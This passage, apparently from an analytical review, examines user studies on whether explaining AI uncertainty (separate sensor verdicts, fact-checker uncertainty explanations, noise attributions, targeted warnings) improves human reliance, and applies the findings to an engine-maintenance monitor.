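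Written explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% and did not significantly reduce how often they overrode wrong advice. The explanations improved accuracy slightly, but there was no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. Even participants who got both separate verdicts and explanations were right only 66.9% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every verdict.

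None of the explanations addressed the conflict between the sources. Each source's explanation covered only that source, and the researchers had barred the overall explanation from using language that would reveal a disagreement. Someone who saw "reasonable" from the photographs and "overpriced" from the specifications never learned why the overall verdict matched one rather than the other, though Miller's review would suggest that this was probably what they most wanted to know.

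### Why real sensors may be different

Mishra and colleagues selected the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its sources agreed. This is a good way to isolate persuasion, because if people follow the advice more when they see agreement, it can't be because the advice is more accurate.

The same choice made disagreement useless as a warning. Participants lost nothing by ignoring it, and they received no feedback that could have taught them what it meant. The experiment therefore shows that people can find agreement convincing when it carries no information, but not whether they would use disagreement that did signal an error.

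Disagreement between real sensors is often a good reason to inspect a part. Suppose two sensors each judge whether a part is faulty, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. On average, they will agree on 82 parts out of 100 and be right about 81 of those. On the other 18, one sensor must be wrong, so an engineer who follows either one has only an even chance of being right.

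Agreement between two sensors is less reassuring when they share causes of error. Suppose each sensor is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are wrong in about 1% of the cases where they agree. If a blocked intake misleads both of them on 5 of every 100 parts, that rate rises to about 6%. An engineer who sees two matching verdicts can't tell which rate applies unless someone has measured how often the sensors are wrong together.

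Disagreement could also expose a stuck exhaust sensor, because on a hot engine its reading would conflict with the turbine temperature.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict means for reliability. They haven't tested either idea, but their results give some support to the first, because all the harm occurred when people saw agreement. For the second, a supplier would first have to check how often the monitor was wrong in past conflicts. Telling users, for example, that "when these two sensors disagreed, the monitor was wrong 4 times in 10" would be much more useful than showing them two conflicting verdicts. Adding more detail may not help, as Mishra and colleagues cite work by Reingold and colleagues in which adding attributions to a simple notice of disagreement could increase overreliance.

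Showing the prediction each source implies is also different from showing how much uncertainty each source contributes. The dust detector adds 2 to the variance on a dusty route, but its reading may still imply the same engine life as the exhaust sensor's. The used-car experiment is good evidence about showing separate predictions, but only indirect evidence about showing contributions to uncertainty.

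### Explaining why a fact-checker is uncertain

A more direct test is to explain the uncertainty in words. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed a method for language models that judge whether evidence supports a claim. They call it CLUE, but it is unrelated to the counterfactual method of the same name. It has three steps:

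1. Measure the uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities for "supports", "refutes" and "neutral".
2. Use the model's attention weights to find pairs of phrases that it links strongly, such as a phrase in the claim and one in the evidence. A second language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
3. Give the three most important pairs to the first model and ask it to explain how they affect its certainty. In one version, the method also forces the model's attention towards those phrases while it writes.

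To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input and measured how much the entropy changed. A faithful explanation should be more likely to mention the inserted word when that word changed the entropy a lot. They tested three language models on two datasets. When they simply asked for an explanation of the uncertainty, the correlation between mentions of the word and the change in entropy was negative in all six combinations, between −0.03 and −0.13. With the version that steers attention, it was between 0.02 and 0.10. This is better, but a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation, so the explanations are still a poor guide to what made the model uncertain.

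The human evaluation also provides weaker evidence for the new method than its first-place figures suggest. Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from simple prompting and one from each version of the new method. For helpfulness, an explanation from the new method came first 73% of the time, compared with 28% for simple prompting. These figures add up to about 100%, so the 73% evidently combines both versions, one of which would come first 67% of the time in a random ranking. For overall quality, the new method's share was 68%, almost exactly chance. Sun and colleagues report that both versions also ranked higher than simple prompting in the full rankings, so there may be a real preference. The raters judged the explanations but did not use them to make decisions.

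*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations change decisions. In the study, 208 people assessed eight claims with an AI's help. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. About a third also saw an explanation of the uncertainty, generated with Sun and colleagues' method, about a third saw an explanation of the verdict, and the rest saw neither. The researchers lightly edited the explanations to make them clear and similar in length. Participants could click to open the two pieces of evidence behind each verdict.

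For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. This resembles an engineer's choice between accepting a prediction and ordering an inspection. Participants only had to reject a wrong verdict, whereas the law questions also required them to replace a wrong answer. Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. A decision was appropriate if the participant used a correct verdict or declined a wrong one.

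| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts used | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Appropriate decisions | 69.6% | 68.3% | 68.7% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

When the uncertainty was explained, people used the AI's wrong verdicts least often, but also its correct ones. The differences in how much people used the AI were not significant, and explanations had no significant effect on whether people used correct verdicts more than wrong ones. The proportions of appropriate decisions, which follow from the first two rows, are nearly identical.

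Participants said they had based their decision on the evidence 68% of the time, more than on anything else, and only three of the 208 never opened any of it. In earlier studies that gave links to outside websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. Making evidence available in the same window seems to be an easy and effective way to get people to check it.

Explanations partly replaced this checking. People without an explanation were much more likely to open all the evidence, but they decided about as well as people with one. An explanation might therefore save an engineer some time. She might also read it instead of checking the sensor, which would be a mistake if the explanation is wrong.

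The uncertainty explanations could also be confusing. For the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build, the evidence included a headline denying that a professor had said this. The explanation listed the headline as a reason for more certainty that the claim was false, then listed a fragment of the same headline as a reason for less certainty, because its words matched the claim. Participants had no way to tell whether this revealed a serious mistake in how the model handles denials or was just noise that didn't describe the model faithfully.

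As in the used-car experiment, the design limited what the explanations could achieve. Warren and colleagues balanced certainty against correctness, so high-certainty verdicts were no more likely to be right than low-certainty ones. People still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the others. Because certainty was unrelated to correctness, explaining it could help only by leading people to the conflicting evidence, which they could open anyway. The same explanations might have been more useful with a calibrated model.

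The experiment also found that people who trusted the AI less relied more on the evidence, with a correlation of −0.29. The paper reports a positive correlation of 0.43 between trust and use of the AI's advice across all participants, but a negative one within each of the three groups. These two findings can't both be right, because the groups had similar average trust and similar average use of the advice.

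### Noisy readings on an inspector's screen

In an older experiment, Wang and colleagues came closer to telling people which measurement was responsible. Their *Show or Suppress?* method samples possible sensor errors. Participants acted as quality inspectors at a winery. A system predicted a quality score from five chemical readings, two of which, alcohol and vinegar taint, had known measurement errors. The inspectors had to accept wines that scored above 50 and reject the rest.

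The ordinary explanation scored each reading's contribution to the prediction. The "show" version added a ± figure to each score. These figures are an uncertainty attribution, which shows how much measurement noise in each reading contributes to the prediction's uncertainty. Their squares sum to the square of the total. For example, ±1.5 from alcohol and ±1.0 from vinegar taint combine to ±1.8.

The "suppress" version instead reduced the scores of the noisy readings. It fits a simple linear model to the system's predictions, as LIME does, but adds a penalty to the fitting:

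λ Σ_j (σ_j w_j)²

Here w_j is the weight of reading j, σ_j is the standard deviation of its error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Large weights are penalized more when the reading's error is large, so the fit shifts some of the weight to other readings. In one example, alcohol's score fell from +2.5 to +1.3. A final version combined both changes.

The analysis covered 131 people, each of whom used two of the displays (one of which had no explanation) for 15 wines per display. People took about 20% longer with the ± figures than with the ordinary explanation (18.3 seconds per wine instead of 15.3), and the figures did not improve their decisions or trust. They made 12.6 right decisions out of 15 with the ordinary explanation, 12.0 with the ± figures and 13.9 with the suppressed scores. Suppression also increased their trust and confidence.

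These results don't show that suppression improves appropriate reliance, because every prediction in the experiment was on the right side of 50. Anyone who always followed the system would have made 15 right decisions. People may have done better with suppressed scores only because those scores made them trust the system more, and the same display could have increased overreliance on a system that made mistakes.

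Suppression would also be a bad choice for an engineer trying to find a faulty sensor. The version that participants used changed only the explanation, which gave the noisy alcohol reading less weight even though the model depended on it as much as before. On an engine monitor, this would make the sensor that most needs checking look less important. Wang and colleagues also describe a version that retrains the prediction model to rely less on noisy readings, which would address the problem itself, provided the retrained model is still accurate.

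Interviews with 12 other people suggest how someone might misread an uncertainty attribution. One man raised his estimate of the total uncertainty when he saw the ± figures for each reading, although they only divided up a total already on the screen. One woman thought the vinegar reading should improve the score, so she used its ± figure to justify adding a point. A planner could easily make the same mistakes with an engine, by counting the dust detector's contribution twice or choosing whichever end of the interval suits her schedule.

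In the main experiment, reactions also depended on people's attitudes to uncertainty. When shown the ± figures, participants who said they tolerated uncertainty well gave estimates 2.1 points from the system's score on average, compared with 3.6 points for those who said they tolerated it less well. Engineers shown the same display may therefore differ in how closely they follow the monitor.

The inspectors couldn't act on what they learned. Someone who saw that most of the uncertainty came from alcohol couldn't order a second alcohol measurement, and deciding what to remeasure is the main reason to want this information. Suppose one of an engine's 16 sensors is faulty. Testing them in random order takes an average of 8.5 tests to find it. If an explanation identifies the right sensor half the time, testing the sensor it identifies first reduces the average to 5. An experiment that only measures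 whether people accept the prediction would not detect this benefit.

### Learning when a model will be uncertain

*Getting a CLUE*, which introduced the counterfactual method for explaining uncertainty, included an early user test with a different aim. It found that the explanations helped people predict which new inputs would make the model uncertain. For example, after seeing several cases in which the monitor would have been more certain if the engine had flown a clean route, an engineer might correctly expect it to be uncertain about the next engine from a dusty route.

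This is evidence that people can learn something true about a model's uncertainty from counterfactual explanations, but not that they make better decisions. Predicting that a model will be uncertain is a different task from deciding whether to follow it. The monitor also shows its uncertainty for each engine, so users don't have to predict it. Being able to predict it would be most useful for planning, such as deciding which routes need extra inspections or more training data.

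The paper recommends showing users which features led to a prediction only when the model is certain. When it is uncertain, users would see only what made it uncertain, because the prediction may be wrong and may depend on chance factors such as the network's random starting weights. This makes sense for epistemic uncertainty but is less convincing for aleatoric uncertainty. A monitor can estimate the average life of engines on a dusty route accurately even though individual engines vary, so an explanation of that average would still be useful.

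### Warnings in the right places

A warning about uncertainty can help a lot if it appears when the AI is wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this with a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it from 24 similar ones. In most conditions, the person can't see which piece the AI has placed. The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people and asked what they would do next.

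With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of wrong placements and could not tell them from correct ones. When the AI described the piece precisely and expressed doubt about its wrong choices, they accepted only 36% of wrong placements and still accepted 74% of correct ones. This improved people's ability to tell when the AI was right or wrong much more than any explanation did in the car or fact-checking experiments.

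However, the researchers had added the expressions of doubt themselves, and only where they knew the AI was wrong. No real system has a signal that perfect. When they used the AI's own uncertainty to place the doubt, people deferred to it but did not make better decisions. That uncertainty was hardly related to the errors. Given one right and one wrong placement, it would have been higher for the wrong one only about 55% of the time. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that a badly placed warning can do more harm than good.

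These warnings didn't say what had caused the doubt, so the result shows the effect of signalling uncertainty, not of explaining it. It still matters for explanations, because if the monitor's interval is no wider for the engines it gets wrong, even a perfect explanation of the interval's width won't help the engineer find those engines. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee that the stated uncertainty separates good predictions from bad ones, so a supplier should check how well it does before spending money on explaining it.

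The precise descriptions are also worth copying because they let the person notice a mistake, whereas "I placed the pink piece" only repeats the instruction. Similarly, a mechanic could check the 
statement "exhaust temperature has read exactly 612 °C for nine flights", but a score of +2 gives them nothing to check.

### What professionals ask for

These experiments mostly used people recruited online, and Mishra and colleagues excluded car dealers and professional appraisers. Maintenance engineers and pilots know what normal readings look like and can often investigate further, so they might respond differently.

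Professionals say they want this kind of information. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which clinicians accepted an AI's findings about images more readily than its overall conclusions, because they preferred evidence they could weigh themselves. Sun and colleagues describe interviews in which professional fact-checkers asked for systems that show how they reached a verdict, especially when the evidence conflicts. These requests are a good reason to build such displays, but they are not evidence that the displays improve decisions.

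The evidence on expertise is mixed. Participants who knew more about used-car prices were more likely to override the AI when it was wrong, which suggests that knowledgeable users may be better at using conflicting sources. But Mishra and colleagues also cite a study of clinical imaging in which more detailed AI output helped the least experienced people most. An experienced engineer may already know which sensor to doubt, while a new one may need the explanation but be unable to tell when it is wrong.
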